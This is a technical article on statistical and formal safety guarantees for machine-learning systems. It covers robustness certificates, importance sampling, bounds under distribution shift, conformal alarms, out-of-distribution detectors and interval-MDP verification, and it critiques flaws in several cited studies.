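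One method draws s images at random and records two numbers for each: the score and the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A verifier or an attack program supplies the distance. Each image becomes a point in a plane. For any choice of ρ and κ, the counterexamples are the points with a distance below ρ and a score of at least κ, which fill a corner-shaped range of the plane. If the sample is an ε-net for these ranges, any range that contains no sampled point has probability below ε.

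With probability at least 1−δ, s independent draws form an ε-net if

s ≥ (2 / (ε·ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + d·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))),

where d is the VC dimension of the family. Corner-shaped ranges can pick out every subset of some pair of points, but never every subset of three points, so d is 2. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula because the ranges lie in the plane of the two recorded numbers, whatever the size of the images. Larger images only make each distance harder to compute.

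For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.005, the formula gives 989,534 images. Blohm and colleagues allow another 0.005 probability of error in estimating how common high scores are, so the overall confidence is 99%. If images with a score of at least κ make up at least 1% of the distribution, fewer than ε/0.01 = 1% of them are less robust than the sample suggests.

Most of these images are needed only because ρ and κ may be chosen after seeing the results. The zero-failure bound needs about 53,000 images for one pair fixed in advance, and the union bound raises that to about 122,000 for 1,000 such pairs.

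The experiments covered 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million weights. Blohm and colleagues compared each guarantee with 10,000 test images, and 211 of 230 runs were consistent with it. At 99% confidence, two or three exceptions would be normal, but there were 19. The researchers suspect that their sampling partly explains the excess, because they used validation images with added noise instead of fresh draws from the true distribution. The comparison is also imprecise because only about 100 test images have scores near the top of the certified range, so two bad ones are enough to suggest a rate of 2%.

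For most networks, the distances behind the guarantee came from PGD, an attack program that follows the network's gradients towards a different label. PGD can miss a closer counterexample, so those guarantees apply only to counterexamples that PGD can find. For the MNIST networks, Blohm and colleagues also used auto_LiRPA, which proves a safe distance around each image. It is slower, so they used only 31,635 images and accepted a limit of 5% instead of 1%.

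With the larger sample, the conditional guarantee also excludes roughly the 1.3% of images with the highest scores, because the sample contains too few of them. A robust classifier can still be wrong, since the method checks only that the label stays the same. Under Blohm and colleagues' correction for a mismatch between the sampled and true distributions, the 1% limit no longer guarantees anything once the probability of some event can differ by half a percentage point between the two.

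### Why an unsuccessful search gives no bound

Suppose an optimiser runs 3,000 approaches, moving each time towards a smaller safety margin, and finds no collision. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply, because the approaches don't follow the deployment distribution and each depends on earlier results. If p is the probability that an approach in deployment ends in a collision, the chance of 3,000 passes is therefore not (1−p)³⁰⁰⁰. The optimiser may have tried only small variations of one approach. If those variations have a total probability of 0.001 in deployment, the passes are compatible with any p up to 0.999.

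*Part-X* (2021) calls falsification methods "best-effort" because they guarantee nothing about the absence of failures when the testing budget runs out. It proposes a search that also estimates the probability that failing inputs exist and identifies the regions where they may lie.

A search is still worth running alongside random tests. If a team has run 2,995 random tests without a collision, its bound holds whatever the search finds. If the search finds a collision, the team can repair the cart and run new random tests.

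### Weighting the results

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous inputs and still estimate p. They draw inputs from a proposal distribution Q, which favours inputs where they expect failures, and give each failure at input x the weight

w(x) = D(x)/Q(x).

A failure that Q makes ten times more common than it is in use counts as a tenth of a failure. The average weighted result is correct in expectation, because

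Σ Q(x) · (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[the system fails on x] = Σ D(x) · 1[the system fails on x] = p.

This works only if Q can produce every failing input that occurs in use. Many testers therefore use a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the tests from the region where they suspect failures and the rest from the deployment distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1−α).

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit for such tests. With confidence 1−δ,

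p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W·ln(2/δ)/(3(N−1)),

where N is the number of tests, Z̄ is the average weighted result and V is its sample variance.

Suppose a search has marked a danger zone that contains 0.2% of the cart's approaches, and a tenth of those end in a collision. There are no collisions elsewhere, so p is 0.0002, but the testers don't know this. They run 100,000 new simulated approaches with α = 0.5. An approach in the zone is 250.5 times as common in these tests as in use, so its weight is 1/250.5. An approach outside the zone is half as common in the tests as in use, so its weight is 2.

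About 50,100 tests fall in the zone and 5,010 of them end in a collision. The raw failure rate of 5% is meaningless as an estimate of p. The weighted estimate of 5,010/250.5/100,000 = 0.0002 is correct. At 95% confidence, the formula adds 0.000007 for the variance and 0.00017 for the largest weight, so the upper limit is 0.00038.

Ordinary sampling would have done better here. Among 100,000 draws from the deployment distribution, the testers would expect 20 collisions, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.00029. Importance sampling measures the zone very precisely, but most of the margin in its limit allows for failures outside the zone, where the testers have only half as many tests. If a verifier proves that no approach outside the zone ends in a collision, the testers no longer need that margin. They can run all 100,000 tests inside the zone, and the limit drops to about 0.000203.

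Dietrich and colleagues apply their formula to sets of starting conditions that engineers computed with a simplified model and believe to be safe. They first use a statistical model to learn where failures occur, by selecting informative test points near the border between safe and unsafe conditions. They then enclose the failures in a simple shape and sample more heavily inside it.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake behind another. The engineers' set was based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the car braked at only 3, and 0.845% of starting conditions in the set led to a crash. As the number of tests, N, grew, the gap between the bound and this crash rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for ordinary sampling. The gap can't keep shrinking this fast forever, because the tests from the ordinary distribution keep the variance above zero.

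The other experiment simulated a drone, described by 12 state variables, that had to stay within a height range. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure rate, while ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137. The gain was modest partly because the learned shape missed some of the failures. Failures were not very rare in either experiment, with more than one run in 120 failing in both. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, adds in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the claim depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate operating distribution.

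### When the search misses a whole kind of failure

Without a defensive mixture, importance sampling can produce a badly wrong estimate with no sign of the error. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a system that has one normally distributed input and fails at both extremes of it. Suppose the system fails when the input is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from inputs below −3.

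A search finds the failures above 4, so the testers centre their proposal distribution there. Only about one in a trillion tests drawn from that distribution falls below −3, so even a million tests will almost certainly miss the failures in that region. The weighted estimate settles at 0.000032, about 44 times too low. The results also vary little between samples, so the usual error estimate makes the answer look precise.

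Two common search methods, the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting, can converge on one group of failures and stop sampling another. The cross-entropy method starts with a looser definition of failure, fits a proposal distribution to the failures it finds, and then tightens the definition step by step. Multilevel splitting keeps the runs that come closest to failing and continues from copies of them.

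A defensive mixture gives some protection. If half of 10,000 tests come from the ordinary distribution, about seven will fall below −3 and correct the estimate. The tests would probably still miss a kind of failure whose probability is 10⁻⁵, but the upper limit would remain valid because the term with W allows for unseen failures.

Arief and colleagues propose a stronger remedy for systems where making an input worse in every respect never turns a failure into a pass. The cart is such a system, because its stopping distance grows with speed and shrinks with grip. Each passed test therefore proves that all inputs that are easier in every respect are also safe. They train a classifier to mark possible failures and adjust it until every unmarked input is proven safe in this way. The marked set then contains every failure, so its probability is an upper limit on p. They estimate that probability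 with importance sampling that covers every part of the set. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), a later version of the work, shows that cross-entropy and splitting can underestimate the risk without anyone noticing, even for systems of this kind.

For the cart, a single passed test at full speed with a = 1.7 rules out a collision at every lower speed and on every floor with better grip, including all the dry floors. But if the brakes worked worse at some medium speed, the condition would be false, and the test would not rule out a collision at that speed.

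## How can failures outside the tested distribution be bounded?

Suppose the cart passes 2,995 random tests in one warehouse, and its owner then moves it to a cold store with frost on the floor. The tests support a failure probability of at most 0.001 in the first warehouse, but they give no limit for the cold store. Two carts could brake identically on every floor in the first warehouse, and so produce the same test results, even if one always stops in time on frost and the other never does.

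The bound can also fail without new inputs, if the existing ones occur at different rates. Suppose the cart always collides on one steep ramp and never elsewhere, and that ramp accounts for one approach in 5,000. The cart's failure probability is 0.0002, so it may well pass all the tests. If the owner assigns the cart to that ramp alone, every approach ends in a collision. A bound for new conditions therefore needs an assumption about how much they differ from the tested ones.

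### When the total change is small

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. For a finite list of inputs,

d = ½ Σ |D_use(x) − D_test(x)|,

where D_test is the tested distribution and D_use is the deployment distribution. The inputs on which the system fails are one such set, so its probability can't differ by more than d:

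p_use ≤ p_test + d.

If the tests support p_test ≤ 0.001 and d is 0.01, the failure probability in use is at most 0.011. The system reaches this limit if 1% of approaches in the new building are on frost and all of them end in collisions. More testing in the old building would barely lower the bound, since even a million tests without a failure would leave it at 0.010003.

The inequality assumes that the same input has the same outcome in both places. If the cart's brakes wear out, more approaches end in a collision, even if each speed and floor is as common as before and d is therefore zero. To use the inequality, engineers must include the state of the brakes in the input.

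The distance between the tested conditions and those in use can also grow over time. Suppose testers have 1,000 failure-free tests from each past month, and conditions drift by 0.001 a month. The zero-failure bound limits the average failure probability across all the tests, so the testers must add the average distance to bound the current failure probability. With three months of tests, the total is 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. With twelve months, it rises to about 0.0067, because the older tests increase the average distance by more than they lower the zero-failure bound.

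Engineers rarely know d. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call it impractical to estimate without the probability densities. Applying the formula directly to two lists of precisely measured speeds gives a distance near 1, even if both come from the same distribution, because the lists share almost no exact values.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a coarser measure that is easier to estimate. It compares only how often a number, such as the stopping distance, exceeds each possible threshold, which is enough when failure means exceeding one threshold. About 18,400 measurements are enough to estimate these frequencies to within 0.01 at every threshold at once, with 95% confidence. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example with prediction intervals where the total variation bound allows a loss of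 2 in a probability that can't exceed 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports intervals with 90% coverage. The coarser measure achieves little for the cart, though, because engineers who can measure stopping distances in the cold store can count how many exceed 3 metres.

### When no input becomes much more common

Another assumption limits the ratio between the two distributions. If D_use(x) ≤ Λ·D_test(x) for every input x, then adding up over the inputs on which the system fails gives

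p_use ≤ Λ·p_test.

With Λ = 10, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.01. Unlike with total variation, more tests help here. About 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of 2,995, bring the bound back to 0.001. But no finite Λ exists if an input that can occur in use has zero probability in the tests.

The two assumptions suit different changes, as the following cases show for p_test ≤ 0.001.

| Change | d | Λ | Limit from d | Limit from Λ |
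|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floors rise from 10% to 30% of approaches | 0.2 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.003 |
| Frost, absent from the tests, makes up 1% | 0.01 | none | 0.011 | none |
| One ramp rises from 1 in 5,000 approaches to all of them | 0.9998 | 5,000 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

In the first row, the mix of approaches on each kind of floor stays the same. In the second, the other approaches keep their relative frequencies.

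Engineers can combine the two bounds. If the ratio is at most Λ everywhere except in an outside region that has probability at most η in use, then p_use ≤ Λ·p_test + η. If the cold store has both 1% frost and three times as many wet floors, the combined bound is 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013, whereas total variation alone gives about 0.21.

A proof still holds when the frequencies of inputs change, because it holds for each input separately. In the three-region bound, an increase in wet floors changes only the weight P(T). With 3,000 wet-floor tests and no failures, the term P(T)·u rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0003 when wet floors become three times as common. If every floor were wet, the term would be 0.001, as long as the mix of wet approaches stayed the same.

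If engineers know the ratio at each input, they can also weight the old test results by it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this importance reweighting. It is importance sampling with the old test distribution as the proposal, and it assumes that each input still leads to the same outcome. But if no test failed, every weighted result is zero, and the upper limit is still Λ times the zero-failure bound when undetected failures could lie where the ratio is highest.

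### A warning system calibrated on past errors

Conformal prediction is another way to limit errors, and researchers have worked out how its guarantee weakens when the distribution shifts. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used it to build a warning system for small drones. A person watches flights, often in simulation, and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The system records the drone's state at that moment as an error state. During later flights, it raises an alarm whenever the drone's state comes too close to a recorded error state.

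The method chooses the alarm radius from N error states as follows:

1. For each error state, compute the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Sort the N distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a target miss rate m, use the distance in position ⌈(N+1)(1−m)⌉ as the radius.

A new error state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N+1 ranks, so the alarm misses it with probability at most m. For N = 25 and m = 0.05, the radius is the largest of the 25 distances.

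This guarantee is weaker than a PAC claim because it averages over possible sets of calibration data. The standard method ranks fixed scores from a separate calibration set. With 25 continuous scores, about 28% of such sets give a miss rate above 5%, but the average stays below 5% because many others give a much lower rate.

Suppose the error states in use come from a distribution at distance d from the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues apply a result that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, which gives

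miss rate ≤ m + (N/(N+1)) · (2d − d²).

The printed theorem has its inequality sign reversed. With m = 0.05 and d = 0.05, the limit is about 14.75% for large N and 14.4% for N = 25. The term 2d − d² comes from swapping the new error state with a recorded one. Each position then holds a draw from a different distribution, which can match the original draw with probability 1−d. Both match with probability (1−d)², so at least one fails to match with probability 1 − (1−d)² = 2d − d².

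A simpler argument lowers the limit from 14.75% to 10%. The calibration data fix the alarm region before the new error state occurs, so the probability of missing that state can change by at most d. Correia and Louizos state this bound for conformal prediction with a separate calibration set, and it applies here because Feldman and colleagues compute their region from the recorded states alone. The more general result from Barber and colleagues also covers calibration data whose distribution changes over time. They reduce the effect of this drift by giving older data less weight, with weights chosen in advance.

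Correia and Louizos also estimate the loss of coverage from new inputs without knowing their correct labels. A classifier scores every possible label, so the score of the true label must lie between the lowest and the highest. These limits on the scores give a limit on the loss of coverage averaged over all target error rates. The loss at an engineer's chosen target, such as 5%, can still be large when the average is small.

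In the drone guarantee, d compares only error states. If the drone starts farther from the obstacles but still hits them in the same way, d may stay close to zero. However, the probability that a flight becomes unsafe without a warning is at most m·β, where β is the probability that a flight becomes unsafe at all. A move to a new building can raise β as well as the miss rate, so engineers need a separate limit on β.

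Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of distribution shift in a simulated room with pillars by varying how often a drone started in each half, which changed the pillars it hit. If the 25 recorded errors included collisions from both halves, the miss rate stayed near the target of 5% however often collisions from each half occurred later. The theoretical limit was much higher, at about 77% for a change from an even split to collisions from one half only. If the records contained no collisions from one half, the miss rate rose steeply as those collisions became more common, and the limit was fairly close to the measured rate.

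Using the warnings to change the drone's behaviour can cause a distribution shift. In another simulation, the original controller collided on 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid the alarm region throughout, it still collided on 32%, mostly near the corners of obstacles. If a drone stays out of the alarm region, any collision happens outside it, so the alarm misses every one. A version that flew normally until an alarm and then steered towards a recorded safe flight collided on 14%.

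### Estimating how often new kinds of input occur

The outside mass η needs separate evidence. Suppose engineers can log approaches in the real warehouse but must test in a hall, where they can reproduce only the kinds of approach on their list. The outside region then consists of the kinds not on the list, and the engineers need to know how common those are.

Good–Turing estimation addresses this problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ kinds occur exactly once among n observations, the estimated total probability of all the kinds not yet seen, called the missing mass, is

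N₁/n.

A kind with probability q occurs exactly once with probability nq(1−q)ⁿ⁻¹ and not at all with probability (1−q)ⁿ. Adding up over all kinds gives

expected value of N₁/n = Σ q(1−q)ⁿ⁻¹
expected missing mass = Σ q(1−q)ⁿ.

Each term in the second sum is slightly smaller, so on average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safe direction.

If 12 kinds occur exactly once in 10,000 logged approaches, the estimate is 0.0012. This is a point estimate, and the simplest way to get an upper limit with a stated confidence is to use a second log. If 12 of 10,000 further approaches belong to kinds that the first log doesn't contain, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the missing mass is about 0.0019 at 95% confidence. If the second log instead had 2,995 approaches and no new kinds, the limit would be 0.001, the η of the earlier worked example. Either limit uses part of the overall δ.

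The method is useful here because the testers can log an approach without testing the cart on it, for example while a person is driving. If they could draw their tests from the deployment distribution, they wouldn't need a separate estimate, because the zero-failure bound already covers kinds of approach they have never seen.

The estimate depends on how the engineers define a kind. If every camera image counts as its own kind, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 1. If "wet" includes both water and oil, the missing mass may be close to zero even if nobody has tested the cart on oil. The engineers have to define each kind so that their tests of it are representative.

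The distribution must also remain stable. A summer log can't be used to bound how often frost will occur in winter. Even in a stable warehouse, a missing mass of 0.001 is the probability of meeting a new kind on a single approach. Over the next 1,000 approaches, the chance of meeting at least one new kind is about 63%.

### Detecting outside inputs during use

A run-time detector can reduce η by recognising an outside input and switching the system to a safe fallback. Only the inputs it misses then count:

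η = P(outside) × P(missed, given outside).

If one approach in 1,000 is outside the tested distribution and the detector misses a tenth of those, η falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. In the three-region example, the total would fall from 0.0011 to 0.0002. But the fallback must also work, because detecting oil on a ramp doesn't help if the cart is already sliding when it brakes.

The miss rate is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1, the detector must recognise all 29 of 29 outside inputs, drawn as they occur in use. If one approach in 1,000 is outside the tested distribution, the engineers need to watch about 29,000 approaches to collect that many. If the cart had no failures during those approaches, the same data would already support a failure bound of about 0.0001 without a detector. The probability of the region cancels out, as it does with tests drawn from V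 and T together.

The engineers could spill oil deliberately and collect 29 examples in an afternoon. Those examples would let them put an upper limit on the miss rate for oil spilled this way, but not for frost.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (2023), Prashant and Easwaran aimed to bound the miss rate without collecting inputs from outside the distribution. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into 16 numbers and learns a distribution for those numbers. They trained it on 1,600 driving-simulator images, all from one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. The detector flags an image if its compressed version falls in a region that contains few of the 200 calibration images.

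To calculate the bound, they draw N random points from the learned distribution, count the number r that the detector flags, and use a formula to turn r/N into an upper limit ε. In their largest trial, the detector flagged 43,235 of a million points, and they report ε = 0.0433. They present ε as a limit on how often the detector accepts an outside input.

The calculation doesn't support that claim. All the points come from a distribution that the network learned from ordinary images, so a flagged point is a false alarm. For example, a detector that never flags anything has r = 0. With a million points and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives it an ε of about 0.00003, even though it misses every outside input.

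Prashant and Easwaran explain that they sample in-distribution data because they can't feasibly learn and sample the distribution of out-of-distribution data. They also assume that the distribution is the same in use as in training, which excludes the changes the detector is supposed to catch. Their trials compare ε with the share of points from the learned distribution that the detector flags. They generated images with rain, darkness and other roads, but they don't report the detector's miss rate on those images.

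The formula is flawed even as a limit on false alarms, because it counts only 97.25% of the flags to allow for mistaken ones. With enough points, the result therefore falls below the false-alarm rate. For the largest trial, the formula gives 0.0431 (not the reported 0.0433), which is below the observed rate of 0.0432.

Feldman and colleagues avoid the central problem by calibrating on real errors, so their guarantee does limit misses, but only for errors that resemble the recorded ones. Neither method can limit the miss rate for failures that could be entirely different from those recorded.

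### How certificates performed under measured shifts

Two studies from 2026 measured what happened to calibrated guarantees when conditions changed. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that handles groceries. At each decision, the robot's control policy adds random noise to generate several slightly different actions, and another program picks the best one. The robot then either carries out that action or does nothing, depending on a learned safety score. An action is unsafe mainly if it applies too much force. The aim was for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe.

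They repeatedly split their data into training, calibration and test sets, and checked how often the limit held on the test set.

| Condition | Median unsafe share | Splits within the limit | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Different sampling temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
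| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues say the limit held under four shifts, but one of those four conditions is the unshifted baseline. The median stayed within the limit under three actual shifts and exceeded it under a fourth.

In the failed case, the noise level was 0.25, while calibration had used levels from 0.02 to 0.20. This condition therefore had zero probability in the calibration data, so no finite Λ existed. The unsafe share rose gradually, from 5.4% at a level of 0.21 to 11.2% at 0.30, but the guarantee did not ensure a gradual rise. The robot also carried out more of its actions at 0.25 than without a shift, so the safety score did not make it more cautious when the danger increased. A separate experiment applied the score to three tasks missing from its training data, and the median unsafe share was above 5% on all three.

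The guarantee was weaker than claimed even without a distribution shift. The calibration limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a 5% limit allows up to 6.4% of the executed decisions to be unsafe.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that answer only when they appear reliable enough. One experiment used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the tasks the assistant can handle, make up 6.25% of the pool used for certification but 18.18% of the official test set. Both figures come from the benchmark's design, not from real traffic.

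If each type of request keeps the same internal mix, this change has a total variation distance d of about 0.12 and a ratio Λ of about 2.9. A 10% limit on the probability of giving a wrong answer would rise to 22% using d and 29% using Λ. In a controlled experiment with 30% out-of-scope requests, the share of answers given that were correct fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

Weighting the calibration data by the exact ratio raised that share to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. When Priye and colleagues estimated the ratio from data instead, the program answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of them right, which was still below the target.

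In another simulation, the requests stayed the same but some confident, correct answers became wrong, much as the cart's brakes might wear out. The distribution of inputs doesn't change, so d is zero, every ratio is 1, and weighting has no effect. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with newly labelled data brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the program answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, it could no longer obtain a certificate.

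Monitoring was too slow to prevent the harm. With a shift of 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. It had correct labels for only 5% of the traffic, or about 100 of every 2,000 requests, and a 2.5% shift adds at most two or three errors to a sample of that size.

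## What does a full guarantee look like for a camera-guided controller?

A controller that steers by camera combines most of the difficulties described so far. It acts on a neural network's estimate of the system's state from an image, rather than on the true state. Each estimate affects where the system goes next, so errors can build up over a run. The images also change with the lighting and the building.

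In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a guarantee for camera-guided controllers in three steps. First, they summarise the errors of the camera and its network in a model that gives each probability as a range. Next, they use a verification tool to find the worst behaviour the model allows. Finally, they check whether the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment.

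### From images to an interval model

Suppose the warehouse cart has a camera instead of a rangefinder. At each step, the camera takes an image, a network estimates the distance to the obstacle, the controller chooses an action based on that estimate, and the cart moves. The engineers know the controller and the equations of motion, but they have to learn from data how often the network makes each kind of error.

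The method divides the possible states into small boxes, called tiles, and the possible estimates into bins. It samples images in each tile and counts how many of the resulting estimates fall in each bin. The Clopper–Pearson method turns each count into an interval for the true probability, and a parameter α limits the chance that the intervals are wrong.

These intervals go into an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a set of states, each with one or more options. Each option leads to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the option. The interval version gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability instead of a single number.

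Here the options represent missing information, though in most uses of these models they are actions that a controller can take. A tile contains many exact positions and speeds, which can lead to different tiles at the next step, so the model has an option for each tile that the system might reach.

A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success over all options and all probabilities within the intervals. Suppose the cart is in one tile and the engineers have the following limits.

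| Camera estimate | Probability | Chance of stopping in time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 to 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 1 metre too long | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 2 metres too long | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.2 |

The lower limits add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. In the worst case, the most dangerous estimate gets as much of this as possible, 0.07, which raises its probability to 0.08. The next most dangerous gets the remaining 0.08, which raises its probability to 0.12. The chance of stopping in time is then 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.924. The model checker repeats this calculation for every tile, working backwards from the last step of the run, to get the verified success probability, 1−β.

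### Checking the model in a new environment

Wider intervals lower the verified success but are more likely to hold in a different building. To measure how likely, Peper and colleagues collect estimates in the new building and use Bayesian statistics. In each tile, they start from a uniform prior, equivalent to one imaginary observation in every bin, and add the new counts.

In one tile of the worked example, 28 new estimates fall into four of eleven bins, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A computer draws many lists from the posterior and records the share in which every probability lies within the model's intervals. This share, 1−γ, is the posterior probability that the tile's intervals fit the new environment.

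The first theorem covers the original environment, and the second covers the new one:

1. With probability at least 1−α over the training data, a run in the original environment succeeds with probability at least 1−β.
2. Given the new data and the prior, the posterior probability is at least 1−γ that a run in the new environment succeeds with probability at least 1−β.

As printed, the second theorem names the original environment where it must mean the new one. It also describes 1−γ as a probability over the draw of the new data, but under the paper's definition it is a posterior probability with the data fixed. The wording above corrects both errors.

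| Quantity | Meaning | Counterpart in a PAC claim |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance that the training data give intervals that miss the true probabilities | δ |
| β | Highest failure probability of a whole run that the model allows | ε |
| γ | Posterior probability that the new environment lies outside the intervals | a Bayesian δ |

α doesn't appear in the second theorem because the theorem compares the new environment directly with the intervals, and α only sets their width. A smaller α widens the intervals, which lowers 1−β and raises 1−γ. Intervals from 0 to 1 would fit every environment but give no safety guarantee.

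For a rough estimate of this effect, consider a single interval and suppose the old and new samples are equally large and nothing has changed. The interval's centre, the new average and the draw from the posterior each contribute about one standard error of variation, so the gap between the draw and the centre has a spread of √3 standard errors. At α = 0.05 the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and the draw falls inside about 74% of the time. At α = 0.001 it extends 3.29, and the figure rises to 94%. A fit of 0.74 can therefore result from a small new sample alone.

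### Results for a simulated agent

The first experiment uses a simulated agent with no camera. The agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers along two edges of a 12-by-12 field. It has access to its own position, but random noise disturbs its estimate of the waypoint. Peper and colleagues divided the field into 576 tiles, each 0.5 units wide, and collected 200 estimates in each.

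With α = 0.05, the verified probability of success for ten starting points ranged from 0.69 at (0, 0) to 0.84 at (7.5, 7.5). In a separate comparison, the model checker bounded the probability of success between 0.58 and 1.00. Direct testing in the same environment gave a success rate of 1.000, with a 99% interval starting at 0.9947. The upper bound on the probability of failure is therefore 0.42 from the model checker and 0.0053 from testing, which is nearly 80 times lower.

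The model is this cautious because it contains many movements that the real agent never makes. It covered every observed run, but only about a fifth of its transitions matched real ones. Small losses also accumulate. The trip from (0, 0) takes about 18 steps without noise, so a 2% loss per step is enough to reduce the verified success to 0.69.

The fit was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the unchanged environment and 0 for ten from shifted environments. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. The smallest displaced the estimates by 2.45 units, more than the 2-unit radius of the goal, and the agent then succeeded in only 51% of its runs. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't label them conclusively as inside or outside the model. Engineers would most need the check for these smaller shifts, since they would notice a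 51% success rate without it.

They also varied the size of the tiles, again with α = 0.05.

| Tile width | Number of tiles | Verified success | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 144 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 225 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 256 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 576 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the earlier results for the ten starting points, which used the same tile width, α and safety property but never exceeded 0.84. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It doesn't give the starting point for the tile experiment, which may have been very close to the goal. Alternatively, the noise level may have been different. The paper gives the variance of the training noise as 0.5 in one place and as a range from 0.5 to 4.0 in another.

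The jump from 0.067 to 0.695 is also suspicious, because it comes from adding just one tile along each side of the field. The position of the tile edges relative to the goal and the barriers may matter more than the tile width. These numbers show that the result is very sensitive to the tiles, but they can't show that 0.5 is fine enough until someone reproduces them from a stated starting point.

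### Results for the mountain car

The second experiment, on the mountain-car benchmark, does use images. An underpowered car in a valley must swing back and forth until it has enough speed to climb the hill on the right. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture of the scene, and the controller receives the exact velocity. Peper and colleagues used 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. Building the model took about 300 seconds.

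The property requires the car to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. The verified success was 0.9991 both from position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and from position 0.3 with velocity 0.06.

Both starts are high on the final slope, at or near the maximum speed of 0.07. Under the benchmark's standard equations, each step changes the velocity by

0.001·(u − 1) − 0.0025·cos(3x),

where x is the position and u is 0 for reverse, 1 for no throttle and 2 for forward. Even if the controller chose reverse every time, the car would pass 0.45 after four steps from the first start and three from the second. The camera could report anything and the car would still succeed, so these two figures say nothing about the camera. The benchmark normally starts the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, and the paper gives no verified figure for such a start.

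The fit for this system came from 50 runs. If each run lasted at most 200 steps, together they produced no more than 10,000 estimates, or about ten per tile if spread evenly. The uniform prior adds eleven imaginary estimates to each tile, so on many tiles it may have influenced the fit as much as the data did.

### Where the algorithms fall short of the theorems

The first theorem requires the intervals in every tile to be right at once. The algorithm divides α by the number of estimate bins to correct for the many intervals within one tile, but it doesn't correct for the number of tiles. If each of the 576 tiles had a 5% chance of a wrong interval, about 29 would have one. If the tiles were also independent, the chance that all were right would be 0.95⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻¹³. Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually right more often than their nominal rate, so the actual probability is higher,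 but the paper doesn't show that it reaches 95%. The proof in the appendix doesn't show this either, because it assumes that the model contains the real system.

A union bound over the tiles would fix this. For the mountain car, with 11 bins and 1,008 tiles, it would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide by Hoeffding's formula, which would lower the verified success.

Another gap is errors missing from the sample. The algorithm creates intervals only for estimates that appear in a tile's sample, so the model treats all others as impossible. If a gross error had a probability of 1% in every tile, a sample of 200 images would miss it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so it would be missing from the samples for about 77 of the 576 tiles. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the standard rule for such cases, which gives an unseen output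 an interval from zero to a positive upper limit. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, for systems with linear dynamics, enough sampled runs can give every transition in the model either a probability of zero or a lower limit above zero.

The calculation of the next tile may also miss some possibilities because it uses only the corners of each tile and each estimate bin. Using only the corners is reasonable for a controller whose output changes steadily, but the mountain car's controller is a neural network that switches between three actions. It could output one action at every corner and another in the middle.

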